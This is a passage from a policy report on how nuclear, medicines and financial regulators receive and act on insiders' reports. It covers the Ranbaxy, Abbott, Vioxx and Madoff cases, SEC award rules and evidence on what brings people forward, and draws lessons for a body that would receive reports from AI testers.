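| Date | What the authorities did | Time since Thakur's first email |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | The FDA inspected Paonta Sahib | 6 months |
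| June 2006 | The FDA stopped considering new drugs from the plant | 10 months |
| February 2007 | Criminal investigators searched Ranbaxy's American headquarters | 18 months |
| September 2008 | The FDA restricted imports of 30 products | 3 years, 1 month |
| February 2009 | The FDA required Ranbaxy to prove that data from Paonta Sahib were true | 3 years, 6 months |
| May 2013 | Ranbaxy pleaded guilty and settled | 7 years, 9 months |

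The FDA had approved 11 of the 30 restricted products after Thakur first made contact. It told Eban that it had "acted appropriately within the scope of its authority", given the evidence it had at the time. The FDA could then only ask a company to recall an ordinary medicine, though David Nelson, a congressional investigator, thought it should have made Ranbaxy recall every drug. Investigators also wanted a case that would survive in court, and one warned Thakur against losing "on a technicality".

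Those reasons do not explain everything. In spring 2006 Rivera-Martinez wrote to Thakur that the FDA was under "a lot of pressure" to approve Ranbaxy's copy of a cholesterol drug. In November 2011 the FDA approved the company's copy of Lipitor, another cholesterol drug, after Ranbaxy moved its planned production to an American factory that was not under investigation. The FDA said it judged each factory separately. Ranbaxy sold $600 million of the drug in six months. A year after the approval, it recalled millions of pills because some contained glass particles.

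Until February 2009, the FDA had to prove fraud before it could block a product. An order that month reversed the burden of proof for one plant. An authority that must prove a danger before acting will need far more time than one that can hold a product until it is shown to be safe. The AI tester has ten days, and the recipient of the disclosure would probably spend all of them gathering proof if the law required it to prove the danger first.

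Thakur had no lawyer until 2007, when a support organisation helped find one. Thakur then sued under the False Claims Act. Ranbaxy eventually paid $500 million, which the law firm Skadden (2013) breaks down into $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million in civil penalties. Thakur received about $48.6 million, or 21 per cent of the federal government's share of the civil penalties. Prosecutors charged no executives. The lawsuit remained sealed until the settlement, and although a 2008 court filing outlined the fraud, patients could not read Thakur's full account for about six years. Sealing a case protects an investigation and could also keep hazardous technical details private, but it does not warn the people at risk.

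### Abbott: a complaint that nobody read

In February 2021 a worker at Abbott's infant-formula factory in Sturgis, Michigan, complained to the Department of Labor about dangerous conditions. Its rules require the department to send the FDA a full copy of complaints from food workers. It did so three days later, but the FDA did not identify the complaint until 7 June 2022, according to The Hill's *FDA took 15 months to act on infant formula whistleblower complaint*. Someone at the FDA had mistakenly archived the email, and Fortune (2024) reported that staff found it only when a journalist asked. FDA inspectors had visited the factory in September 2021 without knowing of the complaint.

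The same person warned the FDA again in October 2021. This time staff received the complaint but did not pass it to senior leaders, who learned of it nearly four months later. The FDA also blamed mail delays, according to the Press Herald. Inspectors did not arrive until 31 January 2022, 102 days after the second complaint. They found bacterial contamination, a leaky roof and lax safety practices. On 17 February the FDA warned parents not to use certain products from the factory, and Abbott stopped production and recalled the products.

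It is less clear that an earlier inspection would have saved anyone. The FDA received reports that four babies had fallen ill with *Cronobacter* infections after drinking formula from the factory, and that two of them had died. It could not confirm that the formula was the cause, because bacterial samples from the babies were unavailable or did not match those from the factory.

The delay may also have made the remedy more disruptive. HHS OIG, the inspector general of the FDA's parent department, cites Abbott's estimates that the company supplied about 40 per cent of American infant formula and made about 40 per cent of that at its Sturgis factory. The factory therefore made roughly 16 per cent of the country's formula, and its closure worsened a national shortage. If inspectors had arrived months earlier, the FDA might have been able to get the factory fixed in stages.

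HHS OIG's *The Food and Drug Administration’s Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* found that the failure occurred because the FDA had not assigned clear responsibility for whistleblower complaints and had no deadline for starting urgent inspections. The auditors recommended training several people to watch the inbox where Labor Department complaints arrived, so that the channel would not depend on one coordinator. The NRC's coordinators and review boards might have prevented both failures.

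The FDA admitted much of this. In May 2022 its commissioner ordered an internal review, which the FDA (2022) published that September. According to Medical Xpress (2022), Steven Solomon, who led the review, said the agency now sorted complaints on arrival and sent them to the right leaders. The FDA accepted all nine of the inspector general's later recommendations. The auditors agreed in January 2025 that it had introduced regular reports to senior leaders on open whistleblower complaints, and in April 2026 that it had procedures for urgent inspections. The recommendation on how to use the FDA's power to order formula recalls remained open. These procedures came four to five years after the first complaint, and the FDA has published no figures on whether it now answers insiders faster.

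### The European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for sale across the EU, while national authorities approve many others and employ the inspectors. EMA's procedure for outside reports is much tidier than the FDA's. Under its *External whistleblowing policy*, staff acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the person the outcome, unless the person reported anonymously. EMA coordinates an investigation if the report concerns a medicine authorised across the EU. It can transfer a report that belongs with another authority and tell the person, but it passes on personal details only with that person's consent. Suspected fraud goes to the EU's anti-fraud office or public prosecutor.

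The European Medicines Agency (EMA) counted 43 outside reports in roughly four years before it adopted a formal policy in 2017, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026) records 66 in 2025. The increase may reflect a better-known channel, stronger legal protection or both.

EMA had no authority over 47 of the 66 reports from 2025 (71 per cent), because they concerned matters such as ongoing clinical trials, medical devices or factories that make only nationally authorised medicines. It sent these to national authorities where appropriate. Of the remaining 19, nine concerned manufacturing, five clinical practice, three breaches of procedure, one safety monitoring and one market surveillance. EMA dropped ten of the year's reports because the sender had not supplied enough information.

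By the end of the year EMA had closed 49 cases, but it does not publish how many it found to be true or what action followed. Its annual report also omits what national authorities did with the cases it sent them. Outsiders therefore learn almost nothing about whether reporting works, even though a person who reports can get a prompt letter from EMA. The large share of misdirected reports suggests that insiders cannot easily tell which authority covers their problem, even in a field with decades of settled law.

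### Vioxx and the regulator's own mistake

Unlike Thakur and the Abbott worker, who accused companies, David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, accused his own agency. The FDA had approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. A Merck trial in 2000 found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug might protect the heart. The FDA added information about the risk to the label in April 2002 but left Vioxx on sale.

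Graham and colleagues then studied the records of about 1.4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider. They found that high doses of Vioxx more than tripled the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death compared with a rival drug. Graham later testified that managers pressed for softer conclusions in August 2004, before he presented the study at a conference. On 30 September Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide, because another of its own trials had shown a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes.

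On 18 November 2004, Graham told the Senate Finance Committee, then chaired by Grassley, that Vioxx had caused an estimated 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Vioxx was already off the market, so Graham was mainly warning about the FDA. He argued that the office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it, and tended to treat new evidence of harm as an attack on its own judgement. The Office of Drug Safety could study a danger and recommend action but had no power to order it.

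Sandra Kweder, a senior official in the FDA's Office of New Drugs, defended the agency at the same hearing and said it had worked with Merck to inform doctors and get more research done. The Government Accountability Project, which represented Graham, said FDA managers had contacted it anonymously to discredit him. Federal law protected Graham more clearly than it protects most drug-company staff, and he kept his job.

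Later events only partly supported Graham's scientific judgement. Graham had said the FDA should reconsider the safety of five other drugs. Of these, the painkiller Bextra left the market in 2005 and the weight-loss drug Meridia in 2010, both at the FDA's request, but the cholesterol drug Crestor is still widely used. In February 2005 the FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 15 that Merck could sell Vioxx again, although the company never did. The New York Times reported that ten of the 32 advisers had recently consulted for makers of these painkillers, and that without them the panel would have voted against Vioxx's return.

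The evidence for Graham's complaint about the FDA's structure is stronger. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office found that the agency lacked clear and effective ways to make decisions about drugs already on sale, and that its safety office had no authority to make those decisions independently. The Ranbaxy case suggests that a similar problem can arise without a scientific dispute. Once the FDA had approved the children's AIDS medicine, Thakur needed proof of fraud to undo a decision that rested on the company's own unverified data.

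There is a reasonable case for letting the approving body hear such reports, because its reviewers know the trial data best and must weigh a drug's benefits as well as its harms. A separate safety office that got credit only for finding danger might remove useful medicines too readily. But, as with the NRC at Millstone, reviewers who once gave a drug the benefit of the doubt have a reason to do so again, and they may be blamed for the injuries if they admit a mistake.

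The FDA and Congress chose to strengthen the agency rather than split it. In February 2005 the government announced a Drug Safety Oversight Board, with members from other federal bodies, to advise the FDA on drugs already on sale. A 2007 law gave the FDA power to order new safety studies and label changes, which it previously had to negotiate with companies. These changes gave the agency more ways to respond to safety problems, but the medicines centre still both approves drugs and decides what to do when they prove dangerous.

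EMA only partly separates safety monitoring from approval. Since 2012 a dedicated committee has assessed the safety of medicines already on sale, but for new medicines authorised across the EU, its recommendations normally go to the committee that advised on the original approval. EMA also depends financially on industry, drawing 91.4 per cent of its 2025 income from evaluating medicines and other business-related work. It screens its experts for personal conflicts of interest, but this does not remove the institution's own interest in having been right. EMA tells outsiders who believe it made a mistake to write to the same inbox as everyone else.

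## How do financial regulators handle reports from insiders?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, receives tens of thousands of tips a year and pays a few of the people who send them. Congress created this system in 2010, after the SEC had mishandled warnings about the fund manager Bernard Madoff for 16 years.

### Madoff: six complaints and no independent check

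Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying clients who withdrew money with other clients' deposits while claiming to invest in shares and options. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, worked this out from outside the firm and sent the SEC versions of the same complaint in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs, including impossibly steady returns and an unrealistic volume of options trades. Madoff confessed in December 2008.

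Markopolos did not work for Madoff, so better employment protection would not have helped. The SEC had his warning and the power to demand records. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), given to a Senate committee by the SEC's inspector general, describes how the agency still missed the fraud. Kotz had reviewed about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people. He reported that the SEC had received six substantive complaints since 1992 and opened two investigations and three examinations, but never verified through an independent third party that Madoff was trading at all.

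The SEC mishandled the Madoff case partly because its staff lacked competence. Inexperienced staff doubted Markopolos's 2005 complaint almost at once, turned down his offers of more evidence, and spent most of their time on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. Private firms with no legal power to demand documents had looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest.

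The SEC also failed to follow up. In one examination, staff drafted a request for trading data from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), an industry body, but never sent it because the data would take too long to review. In another, a financial institution that Madoff said handled the trades replied that it had no activity on the account, and the official who read the reply did nothing. Two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time without knowing it, until Madoff told one of them about the other.

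Kotz found no evidence of corruption. Markopolos agreed and blamed "systemic and structural incompetence" (*Written Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, 2009). He said the SEC's Boston office believed the complaints, but the New York office apparently did not.

The failed inquiries also did harm, because Madoff told hesitant potential clients that the SEC had already examined the firm. An AI developer could reassure people in the same way if an authority answered a tester's report by asking the company for its own results and then closing the file.

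Kotz planned to recommend that the SEC record who decided to drop each tip and why, let only people experienced in the subject make that decision, and check allegations of fraud with third parties. Markopolos wanted a whistleblower office, a case number for every tip, awards the SEC could not refuse to pay, and an annual report to Congress on complaints and the SEC's response. The SEC's existing award program covered only insider trading and had almost never paid anyone.

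### The program that Congress created

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the SEC to pay people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. They receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. The informant need not be an insider, so Markopolos's analysis might now qualify for an award. About 38 per cent of those who received awards in the 2024 fiscal year were outsiders such as investors and competitors, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

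An informant fills in a standard form, usually online. *Why Reporting Accounting Fraud Will Lead to Future SEC Whistleblower Awards*, by Zuckerman Law, which represents whistleblowers, explains that people can file anonymously through a lawyer and still claim an award. With some exceptions, the law forbids SEC staff to disclose anything that could reasonably reveal an informant's identity. When the SEC publishes an award, it normally removes the case name and the percentage paid.

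A tip to the SEC goes first to its Office of Market Intelligence, where lawyers, accountants and market specialists sort every tip and decide which to send to investigators. The separate Office of the Whistleblower, whose staff included 18 lawyers in September 2024, mostly assesses claims for award money. It also answers callers' questions and advises on retaliation and gag clauses, but it does not process tips. It returned more than 3,000 calls in 2024, typically within three working days. The SEC has no comparable deadline for deciding what to do with a tip.

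When a case ends with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a notice, and informants have 90 days to apply for an award. The SEC's whistleblower office recommends an amount, and a panel of SEC staff makes a preliminary decision. The applicant can object before the commissioners make the final decision. An informant who is denied an award can appeal to a federal court.

### How much an award is worth

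Suppose an employee reports that a company has misled its shareholders, and the SEC collects a $12 million penalty. The employee's award must be between $1.2 million (10 per cent) and $3.6 million (30 per cent). When the largest possible award is no more than $5 million, the SEC presumes it should pay the maximum, so the employee would normally get $3.6 million. The presumption does not apply if the employee took part in the misconduct, delayed unreasonably or obstructed the company's own reporting system, and the SEC can also set it aside if the employee gave only limited help. In 2024 the SEC applied the presumption in about 90 per cent of eligible cases.

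If the penalty were $40 million, the maximum award would be $12 million and the presumption would not apply. SEC staff would weigh how important the information was and how much the employee helped. At 20 per cent, the award would be $8 million.

The SEC's largest award of 2024 was about $98 million, shared by two people. About $82 million went to the person who prompted the investigations, and about $16 million went to someone who came forward later and helped with one part of the case. The SEC did not publish the percentage, but the law limits awards to between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected, so the authorities must have collected between about $327 million and $980 million.

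Informants are paid only from money the authorities collect. In September 2025, the SEC approved an award for someone who had saved its staff a lot of time by explaining complicated transactions, but it paid nothing because it had collected no money in that case.

### Rule 21F-17 and gag clauses

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible violation of securities law. The eCFR text, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, expressly covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement, with an exception for some information about legal advice. If an employee contacts SEC staff, the rule also lets the staff talk to that employee without asking the company's lawyers.

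The SEC can enforce the rule before an employer retaliates against anyone. In 2024 it brought 11 cases under it, more than in any earlier year. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over settlements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but barred them from contacting it on their own initiative. Seven other companies paid a total of just over $3 million for agreements that, among other things, required employees to give up any whistleblower award. By contrast, the SEC had brought only five retaliation cases since the program began.

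In 2024, OpenAI's whistleblowers relied on the SEC's powers over contracts that impede reporting to it. But the SEC's rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible breaches of securities law. A contract that stopped an AI tester from describing a model's biological capabilities to a safety institute would not break the rule.

### Digital Realty v. Somers

Somers, an employee of the property company Digital Realty, reported suspected violations of securities law to senior managers but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company fired Somers, who sued under the Dodd-Frank Act. In February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the company because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information "to the Commission".

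Employees of listed companies who report only to a manager have weaker legal protection than those who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report internally, but they must go through an administrative process before they can sue. Dodd-Frank protects only those who report to the SEC. It lets them go straight to federal court, gives them longer to sue and entitles them to double their lost pay.

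Most informants try their employer first. About 80 per cent of the people who received SEC awards in 2016 had reported internally first. After the ruling, a careful lawyer might advise informants to tell the SEC on the same day or earlier, which gives the company less chance to fix the problem itself. British law instead favours reporting to the employer, because that is where a worker has least to prove. If Congress modelled an AI law on Dodd-Frank, the overruled tester, who went to managers first, would have no protection against dismissal until they had also contacted the named recipient.

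### What the yearly figures show

The SEC's count of whistleblower tips has risen quickly, but two people sent a large part of them:

| Fiscal year | All whistleblower tips | From the same two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about 11,400 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | more than 14,000 | fewer than 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

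The total grew by 36 per cent in 2024, although everyone else sent slightly fewer tips than the year before. In 2025 it grew by only 8 per cent, while tips from everyone else rose by more than a third. The total was therefore a misleading measure of the program in both years. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in 2025, including those from outside the program.

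SEC whistleblower awards fell from more than $255 million to 47 people in 2024 to about $60 million to 48 people in 2025, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A few very large cases can cause such a swing, and a single $98 million award accounts for half of this one. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By 10 August it had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people, according to Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026). Those figures average about $3.5 million per person, compared with $1.25 million in 2025, so they seem to contradict the article's title.

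The SEC's annual reports do not give the share of tips that led to an investigation, which is roughly what Markopolos had asked for in 2009. Awards are a poor substitute because they usually come years after the tip and small cases earn nothing. In 2025 the SEC rewarded about one person for every 300 tips from people other than the two prolific filers, which understates how many tips were useful. Roughly one in seven people who claimed money in 2025 succeeded, and the SEC issued final denials to 275 people. Of the 47 people rewarded in 2024, 27 had caused the SEC to open an inquiry and 20 had helped with one already under way.

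Some of the SEC's secrecy protects informants, since a former employer could identify many of them from the name of the case. But the SEC could, without exposing anyone, publish how many tips its staff passed to investigators. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency would now take a warning like Harry Markopolos's about Bernard Madoff more seriously.

### Do awards improve enforcement?

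The best evidence comes from insiders' lawsuits under the False Claims Act. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied more than 5,000 of these lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. During that time, three appeals-court decisions, issued on different dates, increased what informants in some parts of the country could expect to earn. The researchers compared the affected courts with the others before and after each decision. This comparison is fairly close to an experiment because whistleblowers had no say in which judges heard those appeals.

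Higher expected awards led to 6.9 per cent more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5 per cent longer investigating each one on average, which the researchers take as a sign that the information was worth pursuing. The share of lawsuits that the department joined rose by 3.2 per cent, and the share that settled rose by 3 per cent. Those shares should have fallen if money had mainly attracted baseless claims. Informants were also no less likely to have raised the matter inside the company first.

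Dey and colleagues also found that more than a third of whistleblowers said in their lawsuits that the company had fired them. In the long run, whistleblowers' incomes were about 8.6 per cent, or $6,500 a year, below those of similar colleagues, while their expected award was about $140,000. The income figures are rough because they are based on the typical income in each person's neighbourhood. The award figure is an average that includes many people who received nothing.

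Two studies looked at whether the SEC program deters fraud. Some states already had false-claims laws that could expose a company to whistleblower lawsuits if the state's pension fund held its shares, so Dodd-Frank should have affected those companies less than the rest. Berger and Lee compared the two groups and estimated that the probability of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 per cent among newly exposed companies relative to the others. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) describes a study that found a similar result using a different comparison. Aggressive accounting declined more at American companies than at Canadian ones, and did not fall significantly at American health-care companies, which the False Claims Act already covered. Both studies infer misconduct from patterns in published accounts, so they may miss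 fraud that doesn't produce those patterns. Berger and Lee did not measure the program's costs.

Whistleblowers also seem to make individual cases stronger. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, by Call, Martin and colleagues, found that when whistleblowers were involved, penalties were higher, prison sentences were longer and proceedings began sooner. This is weaker evidence, because insiders may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would attract heavy penalties anyway.

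All of this concerns fraud. None of these studies tested whether payment improves reports about a danger that experts dispute.

### Do awards flood the recipient and reward the wrong thing?

Critics of awards argue that the chance of a large payment attracts so many hopeless tips that staff cannot find the good ones. The SEC's figures partly support this, although the two most prolific filers submitted many of the tips, and Congress could deal with them without abolishing awards. The SEC can permanently bar someone who makes three frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in 2025. But this power applies to award claims made after a case has ended, so it does little to stop people from filing thousands of tips.

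Alexander Platt, a law professor, argues that private lawyers now sort tips for the regulators. He obtained data on every whistleblower award up to 2020 from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2022), both agencies made twice as many awards to people with lawyers as to people without. Platt objects that a small group of well-connected lawyers, accountable to nobody, therefore decides which tips get attention. Whistleblower Network News, a campaigning site, replied that the same documents contained no evidence of favouritism.

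The ratio cannot settle this, because lawyers who work for a share of the award will pick the strongest cases and prepare them better, which may even save the SEC time. But they pick cases likely to produce money, so a recipient that relied on them would hear less about dangers that carry no penalty.

The more serious objection for AI is that awards pay for punishment after the event instead of prevention. Defenders can point to the deterrence studies. The SEC also cuts awards for people who delay unreasonably, as it did eight times in 2025, and that year it paid about $2 million to someone whose tip helped stop an ongoing fraud. Defenders can use this evidence to answer the charge that informants will wait for a fraud to grow before reporting it, but it doesn't help someone who reports a danger before anybody has broken a law. If the AI tester's report led the developer to delay the model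 and repair it, there would be no penalty to share and so no award. A scheme for AI would need another source of money, and somebody would have to decide how much to pay for averting a danger.

### How one award nearly exhausted the CFTC's fund

The CFTC also pays awards of 10 to 30 per cent under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The money comes from a fund that it fills with penalties, but under the Act it could add to the fund only while the balance was below $100 million. The same fund paid the salaries of its whistleblower staff. In 2021 the CFTC faced an award of nearly $200 million to one person, which threatened to leave no money to run the whistleblower office. Congress responded that year by creating a temporary separate account for the office's running costs.

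At the 30 per cent rate, a $670 million penalty could produce an award of that size, so the program's biggest successes put it most at risk. The SEC had a larger fund, with about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025. In July 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the CFTC Whistleblower Protection and Program Improvement Act, which is meant to give the program "long-term stability", according to his office's *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026). An AI authority that paid awards could avoid the problem from the start by keeping its staff budget separate from the award money.

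### Britain's Financial Conduct Authority

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, is a prescribed person and pays no awards. In 2014 it and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, advised Parliament against copying the American programs. They saw no evidence that payment brought in more or better reports, and noted that only a few American informants received anything. Later studies by Dey and colleagues and by Berger and Lee weaken the first argument. Britain's tax authority has since adopted an award scheme closer to the American model.

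The FCA received roughly 1,000 to 1,200 whistleblowing reports a year in the first half of the 2020s, a small fraction of the SEC's total. The American financial industry is much larger and the SEC counts tips from outsiders, so the gap does not measure the effect of awards. Receiving fewer reports makes it easier for FCA staff to follow up with each person who sends one.

Unlike the SEC, the FCA publishes figures on what insiders' reports led to. It sorts each closed report into one of four groups: those that led to significant action, such as an enforcement case or limits on a firm's business; those that led to a lesser step, such as a visit or a demand for information; those that informed the FCA's work but led to no direct action; and those that were not relevant. Only a small share of reports leads to significant action, and most fall into the two middle groups. The FCA assigns the groups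 itself, and "informed our work" could describe a vital clue or a note that nobody read again. Even so, these figures show potential informants that the FCA does something with most reports, which no SEC publication establishes.

The FCA can also act against managers who try to find out who an informant is. In 2018 it and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. The FCA cannot award compensation to workers who have lost their jobs, so they must go to an employment tribunal. Confidentiality law also limits what the FCA may tell informants about a firm, so they may never learn what action their report led to.

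## What do the three fields show about a good recipient?

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) received 1,375 whistleblowing reports in the year to March 2026, 22 per cent more than the year before. Insiders' information led to direct action 908 times in the year to March 2025, according to the FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2024/25* (2025), but only 523 times the following year. The FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) attributes the higher earlier figure to staff closing an unusually large number of old cases to clear a backlog. The number of reports an authority receives is therefore a poor guide to what it does with them.

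The main authorities in the three fields differ in almost every respect. An asterisk marks rows whose figures are not comparable because each authority counts different things.

| | NRC (US, nuclear) | FDA (US, medicines and food) | EMA (EU, medicines) | SEC (US, finance) | FCA (UK, finance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Any employee, who sends them to a coordinator | Several offices, including an ombuds and criminal investigators | One inbox | One office sorts tips; another handles awards | One whistleblowing team |
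| What insiders may report | Any "impropriety or inadequacy" in regulated work | Unsafe products and breaches of drug or food law | Problems with medicines | Possible breaches of securities law | Subjects on the government's list |
| Reports a year* | 261 (2024) | Not published | 66 (2025) | About 27,000 (2025) | 1,375 (2025/26) |
| Found true or acted on* | Found true: 18% for reactors, 39% for other users (2024) | Not published | Not published | Not published | Direct action: 42% of closed cases (2025/26) |
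| Deadlines | Acknowledge in 30 days, update every 180 | None for urgent inspections until after the Abbott case | Acknowledge in 7 days | None for deciding on a tip | Letter when the case closes |
| Power to stop the activity | Can refuse a licence or block a restart | Can refuse approval and block imports | Limited: evaluates medicines, but national authorities inspect | Can go to court to halt a fraud | Can restrict a firm's permissions |
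| Awards | None | None of its own; 15–30% under the False Claims Act | None | 10–30% of money collected | None |
| Known failures | Millstone, Peach Bottom | Ranbaxy, Abbott, Vioxx | 71% of reports fell outside its authority | Madoff | Backlog of old cases |

The FCA's 42 per cent does not make it a better recipient than the NRC, because the NRC decides whether each claim is true, while the FCA records whether its staff did anything, even if they only asked a firm for information. The FCA's categories can also shift. In one recent quarter it took "significant" action in 56 cases, seven times as many as a year earlier, but the share of closed cases that led to any direct action fell from 44.3 to 43.0 per cent, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA Takes Significant Action in 56 Whistleblowing Cases, Up Sevenfold*. At the General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates British pharmacies and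 pharmacists, nine in ten of the 69 cases concluded in 2025 led to regulatory action, according to Chemist+Druggist's *GPhC whistleblower disclosures rocket up 208% in a year* (2025). Its rate may be higher simply because its cases are easier to check than a complicated fraud.

### Which features went with action?

Authorities did best when their own staff went to look. The FDA, the NRC and the SEC all had the legal power to investigate, but it helped only when they used it. FDA inspectors exposed Ranbaxy's discarded data after an insider told them where to search, and the NRC interviewed Saint Lucie's operators and learned that they were afraid to speak. But the SEC never checked Madoff's trades with an independent party, and the NRC let the operator of Peach Bottom investigate its own guards.

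Technical staff also mattered, but they were not enough. The SEC's inexperienced examiners could not follow Markopolos's analysis of Madoff. The engineers and doctors who dealt with Millstone and Vioxx had the expertise, but their agencies had already accepted the practice or product in question. A recipient probably needs experts who took no part in the original decision.

The Abbott case is the best argument for a dedicated office, because the FDA lost a complaint that nobody was clearly responsible for reading. But such an office has to handle the reports themselves, unlike the SEC's Office of the Whistleblower.

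There is less evidence that a duty to answer leads to action. EMA answers quickly even when it has no authority to act. Still, a deadline for acknowledging reports lets an insider notice when one has gone missing. The NRC also publishes tables, updated every month, that show how many allegations it has received, has yet to close, has found true and has followed with regulatory action.

Outside checks on the recipient may be just as useful. The NRC has handed supervision of many users of radioactive material to 39 states, and it periodically reviews how they treat insiders. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* describes reviews of 13 state programs. The review teams read the files on 85 of 182 allegations and concluded that the states had responded promptly and appropriately. A similar review at the FDA might have found the Abbott complaint well before a journalist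 asked about it.

### What brings people forward?

Awards bring in more reports but do not make the recipient better at handling them. In the main study to compare industries, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news items per case to find out who first brought each one to light. Employees did so in 17 per cent of cases, journalists and non-financial regulators in 13 per cent each, auditors in 10 per cent and the SEC in 7 per cent.

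The figure for employees is much lower than the 40 per cent that Ganz and Koch cite for whistleblowers. Dyck and colleagues looked only at large companies and credited each exposure only to whoever started it. For example, they credited the exposure of the Enron fraud to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

Health care was very different. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds there and 14 per cent elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues attribute the gap to the False Claims Act, which pays informants when the government is the victim, as it often is in health care. They tested three other explanations:

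- If the prospect of money had attracted baseless accusations, health care should have had a larger share of weak lawsuits. It had a smaller one.
- If employees in regulated industries were simply more willing to speak, other regulated industries should have shown the same pattern. They did not.
- If health-care companies had fewer layers of management, more employees might see what executives did. Allowing for this left the gap about as large.

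The result rests on few cases, since the researchers found only 27 employee whistleblowers to study in detail. Money may also not be the whole explanation, because insiders can pursue these lawsuits without the Justice Department. Epstein Becker Green's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Historic Highs in FY 2025* reports that health-care lawsuits the government had declined brought in more that fiscal year than those it had joined. A few verdicts can swing this comparison, and some may be overturned. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the year's total includes a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen, which is under appeal. Even so, insiders may be more willing to speak when one official's refusal does not end the matter.

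Some evidence suggests that awards protect people as well as money. Leder-Luis, in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, estimated that $1.9 billion in whistleblower settlements saved Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, nearly $19 billion by deterring fraud. In one case, about fraudulent spine surgery, the resulting changes in care modestly improved patients' health.

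Job protection had no visible effect in the study by Dyck and colleagues. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened it in 2002, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18 to 13 per cent. The researchers had little more than two years of data after the change, and auditors were exposing more frauds by then, which lowered everyone else's share. But the researchers offer a plausible explanation, which is that a law protecting someone's current job does not protect their promotion, their friendships at work or their chances with other employers. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 per cent said that they had been forced out or had their duties significantly changed.

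### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) draws lessons for AI directly. Beri and Baker took a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent roughly 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports. They often give results as a range. The lower end counts only the cases where they found clear evidence, and the upper end adds the unclear ones.

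At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers had a moral motive. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27 per cent had a financial motive. Since these reports succeeded, a grudge is a poor reason to dismiss a report. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 per cent, and 13 to 23 per cent received death threats. Half first reported to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually reported to someone outside it.

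Among those who did speak up, doubt that anyone would act had discouraged at least 40 per cent, fear of retaliation 43 per cent and social pressure 47 per cent. This gives some support to Ganz and Koch's view that insiders stay silent because they expect nothing to happen, but not to their claim that this is the main reason. People who never spoke up may have had different reasons.

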